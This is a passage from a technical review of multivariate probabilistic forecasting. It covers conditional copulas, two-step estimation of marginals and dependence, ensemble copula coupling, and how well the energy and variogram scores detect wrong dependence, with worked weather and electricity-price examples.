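The average copula gives the right chance of frost at both stations over the whole winter, so a calibration check that pools all nights would not detect a problem. But if the road authority hired a second gritting lorry whenever the forecast chance for a night exceeded 40%, it would hire one on half the nights with the conditional copula and never with either static copula.

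### When predictors change only the marginals

The mutual information is zero exactly when U and X are independent, that is, when the conditional copula is the same for every x. Predictors may still be essential for the marginals. For example, if the two temperatures and the predictors are jointly normal, the predictors can shift both temperature forecasts by 10°C while the correlation between the forecast errors stays constant, so a static Gaussian copula loses no information.

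*Estimation of a Copula when a Covariate Affects only Marginal Distributions* (Gijbels, Omelka and Veraverbeke, 2015) develops an estimator for this case. *Nonparametric Estimation of Copulas, Conditional Copulas and Conditional Distribution Functions* (Omelka, 2017) summarises the main result, which is that if something is known about how the predictor affects the marginals, the copula estimate is often as accurate in large samples as it would be with no predictor.

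When the predictor is another quantity in the vine, such as the temperature at the linking station, users of vine copulas call the same condition the simplifying assumption. Nagler notes that the multivariate normal and Student t distributions satisfy it, but few other common models do. Whether it holds can also depend on the choice of links. In a simulated example with three variables, it held with variable 2 as the link but not with variable 3.

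Nagler reviews tests on real data and finds mixed results. The dependence between twins' birth weights changes with gestational age, and the dependence between male and female life expectancy changes with a country's GDP. Body mass index had no detectable effect on the dependence between blood pressure readings taken at different times. A test of whole vine models found a violation in measurements of chemicals in water but none in three financial data sets. Many of the violations come from papers that introduce a test or an estimator, and Nagler cautions that their authors chose data to illustrate the method.

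Spanhel and Kurz (2015), in *The partial vine copula*, consider it extremely unlikely that the assumption holds exactly in practice. With enough data, a test will therefore reject it even if the effect on forecasts is negligible. Forecasters need to know whether the mutual information is large enough to outweigh the loss from estimating a more complex model. In large samples, maximum likelihood estimation of p parameters from n independent days loses about p/(2n) nats a day. For 20 stations and 2,900 days, a static correlation matrix has 190 parameters and loses about 0.03 nats a day. Letting every correlation depend on one predictor doubles both figures, so it improves the forecast only if it recovers more than the additional 0.03 nats.

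An average copula can also hide changes in dependence completely. Justus and Vieira (2026), in *Covariate-adjusted statistical dependence representation through partial copulas*, give an example with the copula density

c(u, v | x) = 1 + (2x − 1)(1 − 2u)(1 − 2v),

where x is uniform between 0 and 1. The dependence is negative when x is below 0.5 and positive when it is above, and the average over x is exactly 1, the density of independence. A forecaster who found no correlation among past PIT values would conclude that no copula was needed. In this example the mistake is cheap, at about 0.02 nats, because the rank correlation never goes beyond −1/3 or 1/3.

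### Which two-step methods use the predictors

Chen and colleagues object that the copula step offers no straightforward way to use additional predictors. This is truer of some two-step methods than others. It is true of GCA, whose correlation matrix can change with the seasons through a rolling training period but cannot adjust to the weather expected tomorrow.

The plain Schaake shuffle also ignores the predictors, and its ranks reflect past weather rather than forecast errors, which can make the joint forecast much worse. Suppose the temperature at each of two stations is the sum of a shared part with variance 0.8, which the marginal forecasts predict perfectly, and a local error with variance 0.2. If the local errors are independent, the PIT values are too, and the correct copula is the independence copula. But temperatures on random past dates have correlation 0.8, because the shared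 part varies from date to date. If each station has a 0.5 chance of frost today, reordering today's samples by the ranks of those past temperatures gives a 0.40 chance of frost at both, when the correct value is 0.25. A Gaussian copula with correlation 0.8 would lose 1.27 nats here, even though the mutual information is zero and GCA would lose nothing.

Choosing dates from the same time of year removes only the seasonal part of this false dependence. The problem could not arise in the simplest simulations of Lerch and colleagues, because the observations came from the same distribution every day.

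Shuffles that select dates by their resemblance to today's forecast do use predictors, but in effect they reduce X to a summary S, such as the ensemble means and standard deviations of the target quantities. Even with unlimited dates and correct marginals, a copula that depends only on S loses I(U; X) − I(U; S). For example, a shuffle that compares only forecast temperatures would still mix the valley's clear and overcast nights when those temperatures are the same. Adding cloud cover to the comparison would help, but each added predictor makes close matches rarer.

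Unlike a static copula, ECC also updates the dependence with each forecast, because it takes new ranks from every ensemble. If the weather model represents the cold air that collects in the valley on clear nights, ECC can reproduce the weaker correlation without a statistical model of cloud cover. But ECC does not learn this dependence from observations, so its loss depends on how accurate the ensemble's dependence is.

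In the example with correlations of 0.9 and 0.3, suppose the ensemble has correlations of 0.95 and 0.6. A Gaussian copula with these values loses 0.13 nats a night on average, compared with 0.22 for the static copula. If the two stations share a grid box and the ensemble's correlation is 0.99 instead of 0.95, the average loss rises to 1.7 nats. The log score penalizes this forecast heavily because the forecast assigns almost no probability to even modest differences between the stations.

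The objection therefore holds for GCA and the plain Schaake shuffle, but not for two-step methods in general. ECC still cannot use predictors from outside the ensemble or correct the ensemble's dependence using past errors, but conditional copulas can do both.

### An experiment with fixed marginals

In most comparisons, the marginals and the dependence change together. Yi and Seo (2026), in *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds*, separated them in a test of CLARA, their neural network for weather forecasting. CLARA uses only recent observations from weather stations and predicts a joint normal distribution over five variables at each station: temperature, wind speed, humidity, station pressure and sea-level pressure. The correlations in this experiment are between variables at one station, not between stations.

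Yi and Seo trained the network for 96 South Korean stations and tested it on three summers and three winters, at lead times from 1 to 48 hours. They then kept the mean and variance of every forecast but replaced its correlation matrix. The table shows how much worse the forecasts became, with ranges across lead times.

| Replacement for the learned correlations | Joint log score, nats per station | CRPS of the difference between the two pressures |
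|---|---|---|
| None (independence) | 2.3 to 4.6 worse | – |
| One fixed matrix per lead time | 0.38 to 1.46 worse | 11 to 25% worse |
| Matrix of another station at the same time | 0.57 to 7.9 worse | 7.2 to 15.0% worse |
| Matrix of the same station on another date | 0.05 to 0.35 worse | 0.2 to 1.6% worse |

The large loss from assuming independence comes mostly from the two pressures. Sea-level pressure is calculated from station pressure, so the two are almost perfectly correlated. A correlation of 0.995 between two variables would alone account for 2.3 nats. Without the correlations, the forecast distribution of the pressure difference was 9 to 32 times as wide.

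The fixed matrix is the closest equivalent to a static Gaussian copula, and its loss was consistent across all six seasons and all lead times. But Yi and Seo used the same matrix for every station, so the loss reflects permanent differences between stations as well as changes in the weather. Exchanging matrices between dates at one station isolates the effect of changes over time, and the resulting loss is far smaller.

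Even that figure probably overstates the loss from using a static matrix for each station, because a matrix from a random date is usually further from today's than the average matrix is. In the example with two kinds of night, using the correlation from a random other night would lose 0.66 nats, three times as much as using 0.6 throughout. A static copula fitted separately at each station may therefore provide much of the advantage of the learned correlations.

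The advantage also depended on which pressure variables the network predicted. CLARA sets a lower limit on part of its covariance matrix to keep the calculations stable. When the network predicted the two pressures directly, this limit kept the predicted variance of their difference too high, and the fixed matrix beat the learned correlations. The learned correlations did better when the network instead predicted station pressure and the pressure difference.

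Learned correlations did not improve every forecast. Yi and Seo also scored the predicted probability of combined heat and dry air, which occurred in about 0.5% of cases. At lead times of 6 to 48 hours, the Brier score (the mean squared error of the probability) was about 3 to 4% better under independence than with the learned matrix, and 1.4 to 2.9% better with the fixed matrix.

On a denser network of 724 stations, the fixed matrix worsened the log score by 0.47 to 1.78 nats but changed the energy score by at most 0.15%, so the energy score alone would have shown almost no difference. For five air pollutants in South Korea, the loss from a fixed matrix was 0.16 to 0.28 nats, and the loss from assuming independence was 0.66 to 1.30 nats.

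### Rain and other discrete quantities

The formula for the loss assumes continuous marginals. *Inference, Sampling, and Learning in Copula Cumulative Distribution Networks* (2013) notes that the copula is not fully determined when the marginals are not continuous. Rainfall is one such case. Genest and Nešlehová (2007) examined the consequences for count data.

Suppose two stations each have a 50% chance of staying dry, and both stay dry 40% of the time. If the forecast covers only whether it rains, the only constraint on the copula is C(0.5, 0.5) = 0.4. A Gaussian copula with correlation 0.81 satisfies this, and so does a block copula with density 1.6 where u and v are on the same side of 0.5 and 0.4 elsewhere. Their rank correlations are 0.80 and 0.45, respectively.

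The choice between the Gaussian and block copulas matters only when the marginals change. On a day with a 10% chance of rain at each station, the Gaussian copula gives a 5.7% chance of rain at both, and the block copula gives 1.6%.

Forecasters can end up with the block copula by accident. The distribution function jumps from 0 to 0.5 at zero rainfall, so a dry day has no single PIT value. A common solution is to draw one at random between 0 and 0.5, which gives a calibrated forecast a flat PIT histogram. But if the draws at the two stations are independent, they erase any dependence within that range. For a forecast of rain or no rain, the result is exactly the block copula. For rainfall amounts, the draws affect only the dry cases but still weaken the correlation that GCA estimates.

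ECC has a similar problem when it breaks ties at random. Suppose all 50 members are dry at both stations, and calibration raises the chance of rain to 20% at each. ECC then assigns rain to ten of the 50 samples at each station, choosing them independently, so on average only two samples (4%) have rain at both. If showers in the area usually reach both stations, the true chance could be close to 20%.

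A better approach is to treat a dry day as a hidden normal variable below a threshold and use the probability of that whole range in the likelihood. In the example, this gives the correlation of 0.81 without random draws. However, the 5.7% then follows from the choice of a Gaussian copula, which data from days with a 50% chance of rain cannot confirm. Past days with other chances of rain provide evidence about the copula at other points, as long as the copula stays the same from day to day.

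For rain, we therefore cannot always tell whether predictors change only the marginals. Suppose that on days with a 10% chance of rain at each station, both stations have rain 1.6% of the time. The same block copula then fits both these days and the earlier ones, whereas the correlation of a Gaussian copula would have to fall from 0.81 to about 0.17. A direct generative method does not require a choice between these descriptions, because it generates rainfall amounts without calculating PIT values.

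## How errors pass between marginals and dependence

Forecasters estimate a copula from the PIT values of the marginal forecasts, so errors in those forecasts can reach the copula. Chen and colleagues expect their network for electricity prices to reduce "potential sources of error propagation" because it has no separate copula step, whereas one of their benchmarks chains three stages. Whether an error spreads and how much harm it does depend on the kind of error.

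### The route in the Gaussian copula approach

GCA first uses each marginal distribution function F to turn past observations y into the values z = Φ⁻¹(F(y)), and estimates their correlation matrix. It then uses F again to convert new draws into forecasts. If F is wrong, the PIT values F(y) are not uniform and the z values are not standard normal, so the estimated correlations may be wrong too. The error in F also affects the forecasts directly when GCA converts the draws.

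Some errors in the marginals do not affect the estimated correlation. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, z is (y − μ)/σ. If the forecast is always 1°C too warm and σ is 2°C, every z is 0.5 too low. If σ is always half what it should be, every z is doubled. Constant shifts and constant positive factors do not change correlation, so GCA still estimates the right matrix. The samples keep the bias and wrong spread of the marginals.

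A marginal forecast with the wrong shape affects the correlation that GCA estimates. Suppose the logarithms of two wind speeds are jointly normal with standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.8, and the forecaster issues normal distributions with the right means and variances. GCA then estimates a correlation of 0.71. Transforming two jointly normal variables separately can never strengthen their correlation, so if the true copula is Gaussian, a shape error that stays the same every day makes GCA's estimate too weak.

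Errors that vary from day to day can push the estimate either way. Suppose that, with good marginal forecasts, the errors at two stations have variance 1 and correlation 0.3. A poorer model omits a predictor, such as low cloud, that shifts both temperatures by the same amount each night. If this shift has variance v and is independent of the other errors, each error has variance 1 + v and their covariance is 0.3 + v. The correlation becomes

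(0.3 + v)/(1 + v),

which is 0.65 when v = 1. If the omitted predictor instead warms one station whenever it cools the other, the correlation is (0.3 − v)/(1 + v), or −0.35.

| Error in both marginal forecasts | GCA's estimate when the true correlation is 0.3 |
|---|---|
| Same shift every day | 0.30 |
| Spread wrong by the same factor every day | 0.30 |
| Normal forecast for the lognormal wind speeds | 0.20 |
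| Omitted shift of variance 1, the same at both stations | 0.65 |
| Omitted shift of variance 1, independent at each station | 0.15 |
| Omitted shift of variance 1, opposite at the two stations | −0.35 |

### A copula belongs to its marginals

The correct correlation for the poorer marginals is 0.65. If the forecaster has calibrated these marginals by widening them to variance 2, GCA gives the correct joint distribution for someone who does not know the cloud cover. A CGM without cloud cover as an input would have the same target distribution. Omitting the predictor loses information, but the two-step method does not add to that loss.

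The joint forecast becomes wrong when the forecaster improves the marginals but keeps the old copula, which has a correlation of 0.65. Once the marginal forecasts account for cloud cover, the remaining errors have a correlation of 0.3. If each station has a 50% chance of frost, the old copula gives a 36% chance of frost at both, when the correct value is 30%. It loses 0.17 nats a night compared with the correct copula, while assuming independence would lose only 0.05.

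The better marginals should have improved the joint logarithmic score by 0.47 nats. With the old copula the improvement is only 0.30, so more than a third of the gain is lost. The two-step method has the advantage that marginals can be replaced separately, but the forecaster must then re-estimate the copula. For GCA this takes little computation, but it requires the new marginal model's forecasts for past days.

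The marginals should not be trained on those past days. A flexible network can fit part of the noise in its training data, so its errors there are smaller than on new days and may be correlated differently.

In Chen and colleagues' weather study, GCA transforms the observations with the same marginals it later uses for sampling, so EMOS and DRN each get their own correlation matrix. ECC applies the same raw-ensemble ranks to both. Neither errors nor improvements in the marginals affect these ranks. If DRN accounts for a predictor that affects all stations, less dependence remains in its errors, but ECC still imposes as much dependence as before.

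### What two-step estimation costs

Statisticians have studied the same problem for parametric copulas. Dias (2022), in *Maximum pseudo-likelihood estimation in copula models for small weakly dependent samples*, sets out the three main ways to estimate them. Joint maximum likelihood chooses the marginal parameters β and the copula parameter θ together, to maximise

Σ_i log c_θ(F_1(y_i1; β_1), ..., F_D(y_iD; β_D)) + Σ_i Σ_d log f_d(y_id; β_d),

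where i runs over the days, d over the quantities, and f_d is the density of marginal d. The marginal parameters appear in both sums, so the copula influences their estimates.

Inference functions for margins, the two-stage method of Joe and Xu, first maximises the second sum with respect to β, then holds β fixed and maximises the first sum with respect to θ. TACTiS-2 also follows this method. It provides the standard theory behind two-step forecasting, although EMOS usually minimises the CRPS in the first step instead.

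The third method, which Genest, Ghoudi and Rivest published in 1995, needs no parametric marginals. It replaces F_d(y_id) with R/(n + 1), where R is the rank of y_id among the n observed values of that quantity, and then chooses θ as before. Dias calls it maximum pseudo-likelihood.

Estimating each marginal separately can lose precision, as a linear example shows. Suppose the temperature at each of two stations is an unknown coefficient times one predictor, plus a normal error. The two predictors are uncorrelated, and the errors have correlation ρ. Joint estimation can use the error at station B to remove part of the noise at station A. In large samples, this multiplies the variance of A's estimated coefficient by 1 − ρ², making it 9% lower than under separate estimation if ρ = 0.3 and 64% lower if ρ = 0.8.

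If both stations use the same predictors, joint estimation is no more efficient than separate estimation in this example. Giving every marginal model all the relevant predictors, which is already advisable under the conditional form of Sklar's theorem, therefore also removes the loss of efficiency.

According to Dias, Joe's 2005 analysis found that inference functions for margins are highly efficient overall but can lose some efficiency when dependence is strong. The advantage of joint estimation also depends on the loss function. Doosoo Kim (2024) notes that joint estimation is more efficient in large samples if it maximises the true log-likelihood. For other objectives, he proves the same result only under certain testable conditions. The usual argument for joint likelihood therefore does not automatically apply to a network trained on the energy score.

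For the Gaussian copula, the rank method loses no precision in large samples. The forecaster converts each value's rank R to Φ⁻¹(R/(n + 1)) and correlates the results. *Semiparametric Copula Models* (2015) gives Klaassen and Wellner's 1997 result that this estimate is efficient. Its standard error is the same as that of an ordinary correlation between normal variables, so a forecaster who does not know the shape of the marginals can estimate the correlation as precisely as one who knows they are normal but must estimate their means and variances. Dias reports that such efficiency is the exception and that Genest and Werker identified only two cases, independence and the Gaussian copula.

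*Semiparametric estimation of the dependence parameter of the error terms* (Kim, Silvapulle and Silvapulle, 2007) extends the rank method to linear regressions, which brings it closer to forecasting. The method first fits the regressions, then estimates the copula using the empirical distributions of the residuals in place of parametric marginals. In large samples, estimating the regression coefficients does not make the estimate of the copula parameter less accurate.

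### Simulations with the wrong marginals

Fermanian and Scaillet (2004), in *Some Statistical Pitfalls in Copula Modeling for Financial Applications*, measured the effect of fitting marginals with the wrong shape. They simulated pairs of values with Student t marginals with three degrees of freedom, which have heavy tails, and fitted normal distributions to them. They used a Frank copula, a one-parameter family in which θ = 0 means independence and larger values mean stronger positive dependence. The table shows results for samples of 1,000 pairs, averaged over 1,000 repetitions.

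| Method | Bias when θ = 1 | Bias when θ = 2 | Mean squared error when θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint likelihood, normal marginals | 0.79 | 1.26 | 0.96 |
| Two-step likelihood, normal marginals | 0.72 | 1.08 | 0.74 |
| Rank method | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.036 |
| Joint likelihood, correct marginals | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.036 |

When the true θ is 1, the two-step method's estimates average 1.72 with 1,000 pairs. This corresponds to a Kendall's tau (a rank correlation) of 0.19 instead of 0.11. More data do not reduce the bias, which is 0.61 with 200 pairs and 0.72 with 1,000.

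Estimating the marginals and the dependence parameter together made the bias worse, so an error in the marginals affected the dependence parameter even without a separate second step. This weakens the general claim about error propagation, but it does not test the CGM, which makes no assumption about the shape of the marginals.

The bias here is upwards, whereas the lognormal example weakened the correlation, probably because the two methods estimate dependence differently. When Student t data are transformed using a normal distribution with the same variance, about 67% of the PIT values fall in the middle half of the unit interval. A stronger Frank copula has a higher density at the centre of the unit square, so maximum likelihood can partly fit this bunching by raising θ. GCA's simple correlation does not respond in this way.

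The rank method matched the correctly specified likelihood almost exactly. Silvapulle, Kim and Silvapulle (2004), in *Robustness of a semiparametric estimator of a copula*, also simulated correct and incorrect marginals and concluded that the rank method was better than the parametric ones. Dias cites the same team's extensive 2007 simulation study, which found that neither joint likelihood nor inference functions for margins is robust to incorrect marginals. However, the rank method can overstate dependence in small samples when the true dependence is weak. Dias reduces this bias by replacing R/(n + 1), the expected position of the R-th smallest of n uniform values, with the median or most likely position.

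Forecasters can use the same idea in GCA by ranking each station's past PIT values before applying Φ⁻¹. Ranking the raw observations instead would bring back the false dependence of the Schaake shuffle. For the lognormal wind speeds, the ranks recover the correlation of 0.8, because a distortion that preserves order leaves the ranks unchanged. Ranking does not correct for the omitted predictor, because low cloud changes the order of the errors, so the estimate stays close to 0.65.

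### Errors that two-step methods contain

Estimating the marginals separately protects them from a bad copula, because adding the copula does not change them. Dias lists this protection as an advantage of two-step estimation, and medical statisticians have measured it.

*Two-Stage Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Semiparametric Copula-based Regression Models* (2023) simulates patients who may relapse before they die, with 400 patients per sample and a Kendall's tau of 0.6 between the times of relapse and death. To test the effect of choosing the wrong copula, it fits a Clayton copula, in which dependence is strongest among low values, to data from a Gumbel copula, in which dependence is strongest among high values, and vice versa. With the correct copula, joint and two-stage estimation had similar bias in the coefficients for time to death. With the wrong one, the bias of joint estimation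 increased substantially, but that of two-stage estimation did not change.

*Stage-wise semiparametric analysis of multivariate event times under informative censoring* (2025) shows both effects in one procedure. It estimates the marginal for each non-fatal event together with a copula linking that event to death, and later adds a copula between the non-fatal events. A wrong copula in the early stage biased the marginal estimated with it but no others, and a wrong copula in the later stage biased no marginals.

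*Bayesian Computation of Copula-based Multivariate Models with an Application to Doping Detection* (2026) cites a theoretical result that, when the marginal models are correct, inferences about their parameters remain reliable in large samples even if the copula is wrong, but inferences about dependence require both the marginal models and the copula to be correct. The paper adds that two-step estimates of dependence are particularly vulnerable to a wrong copula because they do not carry forward uncertainty that a joint model could partly absorb.

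Joint training can also distort the marginals to offset a fault in the dependence, as the result of Spanhel and Kurz on static copulas implies. Return to the two stations whose errors have variance 1 and correlation 0.3, and suppose that the model can only produce a correlation of 0.65, perhaps because it uses one value for many pairs. If r is the model's correlation and ρ the true one, joint maximum likelihood sets both variances to

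(1 − rρ)/(1 − r²),

which is 1.39. The wider distributions make the model's excessive correlation less costly, and the joint loss falls from 0.17 to 0.10 nats. But each marginal is now too wide. It loses 0.025 nats, and its CRPS is 0.7% worse. A two-step method would keep the correct variance of 1 and accept the larger joint loss.

The distorted marginals are better for someone who needs only the joint distribution and judges it by the logarithmic score, but worse for a weather service that also publishes a forecast for each station. With enough flexibility and unlimited data, the CGM would not need to distort the marginals to improve its joint score, but real networks have limited flexibility and limited training data. The CGM's scores at single stations therefore matter as well as its joint scores.

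### Errors along a path

Some models generate a path one step at a time and use each simulated value as input for the next. A small error in the rule for one step then affects every later value.

Suppose an electricity price's deviation from its usual level is 0.9 times the previous deviation plus normal noise with a standard deviation of €1. A model estimates the factor as 0.95. If the price starts €10 above its usual level, the model's mean forecast for the next step is €9.50 above that level, when it should be €9.00 above. Ten steps ahead, it is €5.99 above instead of €3.49. The error has grown from €0.50 to €2.50, and the forecast distribution at that step is also 19% too wide.

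Averaged over typical starting prices, the marginal forecast loses 0.0066 nats at step one and 0.053 nats, eight times as much, at step ten. The logarithmic score for the whole path does not show this growth because it is a sum of one-step scores, each of which uses the observed price at the previous step. The loss for ten steps is therefore ten times 0.0066 nats. A developer who checks only the one-step scores or their sum will not see how much worse the later marginals are.

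An error in a simulated value can shrink or grow over later steps. If the factor of 0.9 is correct but one simulated price is €1 too high, only €0.35 of that error remains after ten steps. In a system that amplifies small differences, such as the atmosphere, the same error would grow. Neural networks trained only on observed histories have a further problem, because their simulated values may be unlike anything in the training data. FGN's training over up to eight successive steps addresses this by scoring the model on forecasts that start from its own output.

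Copula models can also generate paths this way, and an error in the copula parameter then affects every step. *Efficient estimation of copula-based semiparametric Markov models* (2009) simulated series of 1,000 values in which a Clayton copula links each value to the next. The marginals were again Student t with three degrees of freedom. When the true copula parameter was 2, joint likelihood with the correct marginals gave an average estimate of 1.99. The average rose to 2.40 with normal marginals and to 2.96 with extreme-value marginals, so paths simulated from these estimates would be too persistent.

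When the true dependence parameter was 10, which means very strong dependence from one value to the next, the two-step estimator with an empirical marginal averaged only 7.1. Joint likelihood came closer, averaging 9.7 with a flexible marginal and 11.4 with incorrect normal marginals. Joint estimation can therefore have a clear advantage for strongly persistent series, provided that it does not impose the wrong shape on the marginals.

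EMOS and the CGM can both forecast without using their own earlier forecasts as inputs. EMOS can fit separate coefficients for each lead time, so an error in the first hour's forecast does not carry into the second hour's. The electricity version of the CGM outputs all ten prices at once.

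## Whether the energy score detects wrong dependence

Networks such as the CGM learn dependence by minimising the energy score, and researchers then use the same score to compare these networks with copula-based methods. If the score barely changes when the dependence is wrong, training will do little to correct the dependence, and the comparison will mostly measure how well each method forecasts the marginals.

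### The cost of ignoring a correlation of 0.8

Suppose the temperatures at two stations are standard normal with correlation 0.8, and a forecaster gets both marginals right but assumes independence. If W is a bivariate normal vector with mean zero, and its covariance matrix has eigenvalues λ1 ≥ λ2, its expected length is

E‖W‖ = √(2λ1/π) · J(1 − λ2/λ1), with J(m) = ∫ √(1 − m sin²t) dt from t = 0 to π/2.

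The difference between a forecast vector and the outcome has this form, and its covariance matrix is the sum of the forecast's and the truth's. For the correct forecast, the eigenvalues of this sum are 3.6 and 0.4, so the expected distance is 1.686. The spread term is half of that, so the expected energy score is 0.843. For the forecast of independence, the eigenvalues are 2.8 and 1.2, the expected distance is 1.754 and the spread term is 0.886, so the expected score is 0.868. This score is only 3% worse, although the forecast chance of frost at both stations is 0.25 instead of 0.40. The logarithmic score worsens by −½ log(1 − 0.8²) = 0.51 nats.

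The energy score changes so little because it averages over directions. In two dimensions, it equals π/2 times the average CRPS of the weighted sums y1·cos θ + y2·sin θ over all directions θ. The forecast that assumes independence has the right distribution for each station alone, so its CRPS for each station is unaffected. Its CRPS is 2% worse for the sum of the two temperatures and 23% worse for their difference. Its average CRPS over all directions is only 3% worse.

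An error in the marginals can easily raise the energy score more than ignoring the correlation does. A bias of a quarter of a standard deviation at both stations would raise it by about as much, and so would making both forecasts 37% too wide. Drawing 50 random samples instead of using the full distribution raises it by 2%.

In training, the last part of the correction to the correlation matters most. When a network has reached a correlation of 0.6, its energy score is only 0.3% above the best possible, but its log score is still 0.10 nats worse than the best possible, and it forecasts a 35% chance of frost at both stations.

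### Studies that found the energy score insensitive

Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, simulated 1,000 outcomes from a bivariate normal distribution and scored each forecast with 1,000 draws. They changed the forecast's mean, variance or correlation, one at a time. When the true correlation was 0.8, forecasting any other correlation between 0 and 1 raised the score by less than 4%, and forecasting 0.4 raised it by less than 2%.

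They also derived the largest possible penalty for ignoring positive correlation when the means and variances are right. It occurs when all quantities are perfectly correlated, and is 7.4% for two quantities and less than 15% for any number. The penalty can be larger when the forecast correlation has the wrong sign. If the true correlation is 1 and the forecast correlation is −1, the formula above gives a penalty of 22%.

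Pinson and Tastu concluded that the energy score is much more sensitive to errors in the mean than to errors in the variance or correlation. But their plot for the mean includes errors of more than ten standard deviations, so the changes in the score are large partly because the errors they chose are large.

Michael Scheuerer and Thomas Hamill proposed the variogram score as an alternative in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities* (2015). They compared it with the energy and Dawid-Sebastiani scores in simulations of 5 or 15 quantities with normal or Poisson distributions. According to the summary in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (Alexander, Coulon and colleagues, 2021), the energy score again responded weakly to wrong dependence, and only the variogram score with p = 0.5 always ranked the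 forecasts correctly.

For a more realistic test, Alexander and colleagues fitted eight models to daily data on eight exchange rates, eight interest rates or eight commodity indices. They then treated each model in turn as the truth, drew 5,000 outcomes from it on each of 50 to 82 dates, and scored all eight models. The table shows the ratio of the models' scores to the true model's score, averaged across all choices of true model. It also shows how often a wrong model beat the true one on a single outcome when the true model had changing volatilities and correlations.

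| Score | Average ratio to the true model's score | Wrong model scored better |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 1.23 | 39–42% |
| Variogram score, p = 0.5 | 2.79 | 31–32% |
| Variogram score, p = 1 | 5.30 | 39–42% |
| Variogram score, p = 2 | 78.13 | 50–54% |

The variogram score with p = 2 has by far the largest ratio and the most errors, so a large relative change does not make a score reliable. The models also differ in their marginals, so the study does not isolate sensitivity to dependence.

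Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of dependence in *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths*. They took marginal forecasts from three pretrained time-series models on 14 tasks and gave every method the same values to rearrange. With 100 paths, adding correlations between series improved the energy score by 0.02% over independence, but improved a variogram score for pairs of series by 4.7%. Adding correlations over time improved the energy score by 2.7% and a variogram score for pairs of times by 21.6%.

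### What the variogram score misses

The variogram score misses an equal bias at every station, and it can also miss errors in spread and correlation that cancel each other. Suppose two normally distributed temperatures each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Their difference has variance 2(1 − 0.8) = 0.4. A normal forecast with variance 0.5 and correlation 0.6 gives the difference the same variance, 2 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.4. This forecast gets the same variogram score as the correct one for every p, although it is too narrow and its correlation is too low.

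The variogram score also cannot detect dependence that appears only among three or more quantities. Suppose a forecast draws independent standard normal temperatures for three stations, with 0 as the freezing point, and then changes the sign of the third whenever the product of the three is negative. Every pair is still independent, so the forecast gets the same variogram score as one with full independence. But the three stations are never all below freezing at once, whereas under full independence the probability of this is 12.5%.

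The order p determines how much large differences count. With p = 2, the score contains fourth powers of the observed differences, so a few extreme outcomes can dominate the average. When a normal forecast wrongly ignores a correlation of 0.8, p = 2 detects the error more easily than p = 0.5. But when the forecast wrongly assumes that correlation and the variables are actually independent, reaching a Diebold-Mariano statistic of 2 takes about 50 forecasts with p = 2 and 26 with p = 0.5. Heavy-tailed data, such as the financial returns in Alexander and colleagues' study, make p = 2 even less reliable.

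The choice of pairs matters too. *STIPP* (2026), a study of weather post-processing in the French Alps, notes that weakly correlated quantities give a weak signal compared with the noise, so it calculates the score over groups of five neighbouring stations. *Generation and Evaluation of Space-Time Trajectories of Photovoltaic Power* (2016) follows Scheuerer and Hamill's advice to give weakly correlated pairs less weight, and suggests weights that fall with distance.

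### A small difference can still be significant

The energy score is strictly proper, so the correct joint distribution scores best given enough data and an accurate calculation. Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, argue that the score's critics were wrong to judge it by percentage changes. Whether a score can distinguish two forecasts also depends on how much the score difference varies from case to case, which the Diebold-Mariano test takes into account.

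The example with correlation 0.8 supports them. The table compares the forecast of independence with the correct one.

| Score | Mean difference | Standard deviation of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.025 | about 0.04 |
| Variogram score for the pair, p = 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.18 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.51 | 0.80 |

The variogram score more than doubles while the energy score rises by only 3%, but the mean score difference is about 0.6 times its standard deviation for all three scores. With any of them, it would take roughly 10 to 12 independent forecasts to reach a Diebold-Mariano statistic of 2.

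Ziel and Berk repeated Pinson and Tastu's study with 512 outcomes and 16,384 draws per forecast. When the true correlation was 0, the energy score gave a test statistic of about 4 or more for forecast correlations of 0.4 and above. The Dawid-Sebastiani score, which suits normal data, also reached that level from 0.4, and the variogram score with p = 1 reached it from 0.6.

They then compared biases, wrong variances and wrong correlations, each chosen to be an error of 0.35 nats. With 256 outcomes, the energy score's average test statistics ranged from about 3 to 8, so it detected every error. The variogram score missed a shift in the mean.

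In a third study, a peak occurred at random in one of three quantities. The variogram and Dawid-Sebastiani scores each failed to detect at least one of the wrong forecasts, while the energy score detected all of them with only 32 outcomes. However, the energy score needed far more draws per forecast than the variogram score. It needed about 1,000 to reach its full power against several of the wrong forecasts, and even 16,384 may have been too few against two others.

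Many practical comparisons have more quantities and less data. In *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023), Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues set the size of each forecast error so that the logarithmic score would detect it 80% of the time, at a 5% false-alarm rate. The table shows how often other scores detected the same errors at their best sample size, averaged over the number of quantities. Ranges cover two ways of calculating a score.

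| Forecast error | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score | Dawid-Sebastiani score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omits equal correlations between all quantities | 8–9% | 21–25% | 24% | 51% |
| Adds equal correlations between all quantities | 8–9% | 15–18% | 11% | 29% |
| Omits correlations within separate pairs | 8% | 11% | 21% | 38% |
| Mean too high for every quantity | 77–84% | 76–83% | 10% | 38% |

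When the forecast omitted equal correlations between the quantities, the energy score reached 50% power only with about 16 quantities and at least 8,192 samples per forecast. Marcotte and colleagues estimate that the energy score would need hundreds or thousands of outcomes, instead of 30, to match the logarithmic score. They note that a popular electricity dataset has 5,790 time points, but researchers typically use seven for evaluation.

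The errors above were deliberately hard to detect. In a test based on solar power, Marcotte and colleagues removed all the correlations from a realistic forecast of 9,864 values. With 30 outcomes and 100 samples per forecast, the energy and variogram scores detected this every time, while the CRPS did no better than chance. The CRPS always detected a constant added to all the values, whereas the energy score detected it 19% of the time and the variogram score 5%. The energy score can therefore detect strong dependence errors across many quantities, but when it finds no difference between two forecasts, that is weak evidence that their dependence is equally good.

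Chen and colleagues note that the CGM can also be trained with a loss other than the energy score. Any positively weighted sum of the energy and variogram scores is strictly proper, and one graph neural network for weather post-processing uses such a sum. Adding the variogram score increases the penalty for errors in pairwise differences, while the energy score still penalises errors that do not show up in those differences.

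### Scoring dependence apart from the marginals

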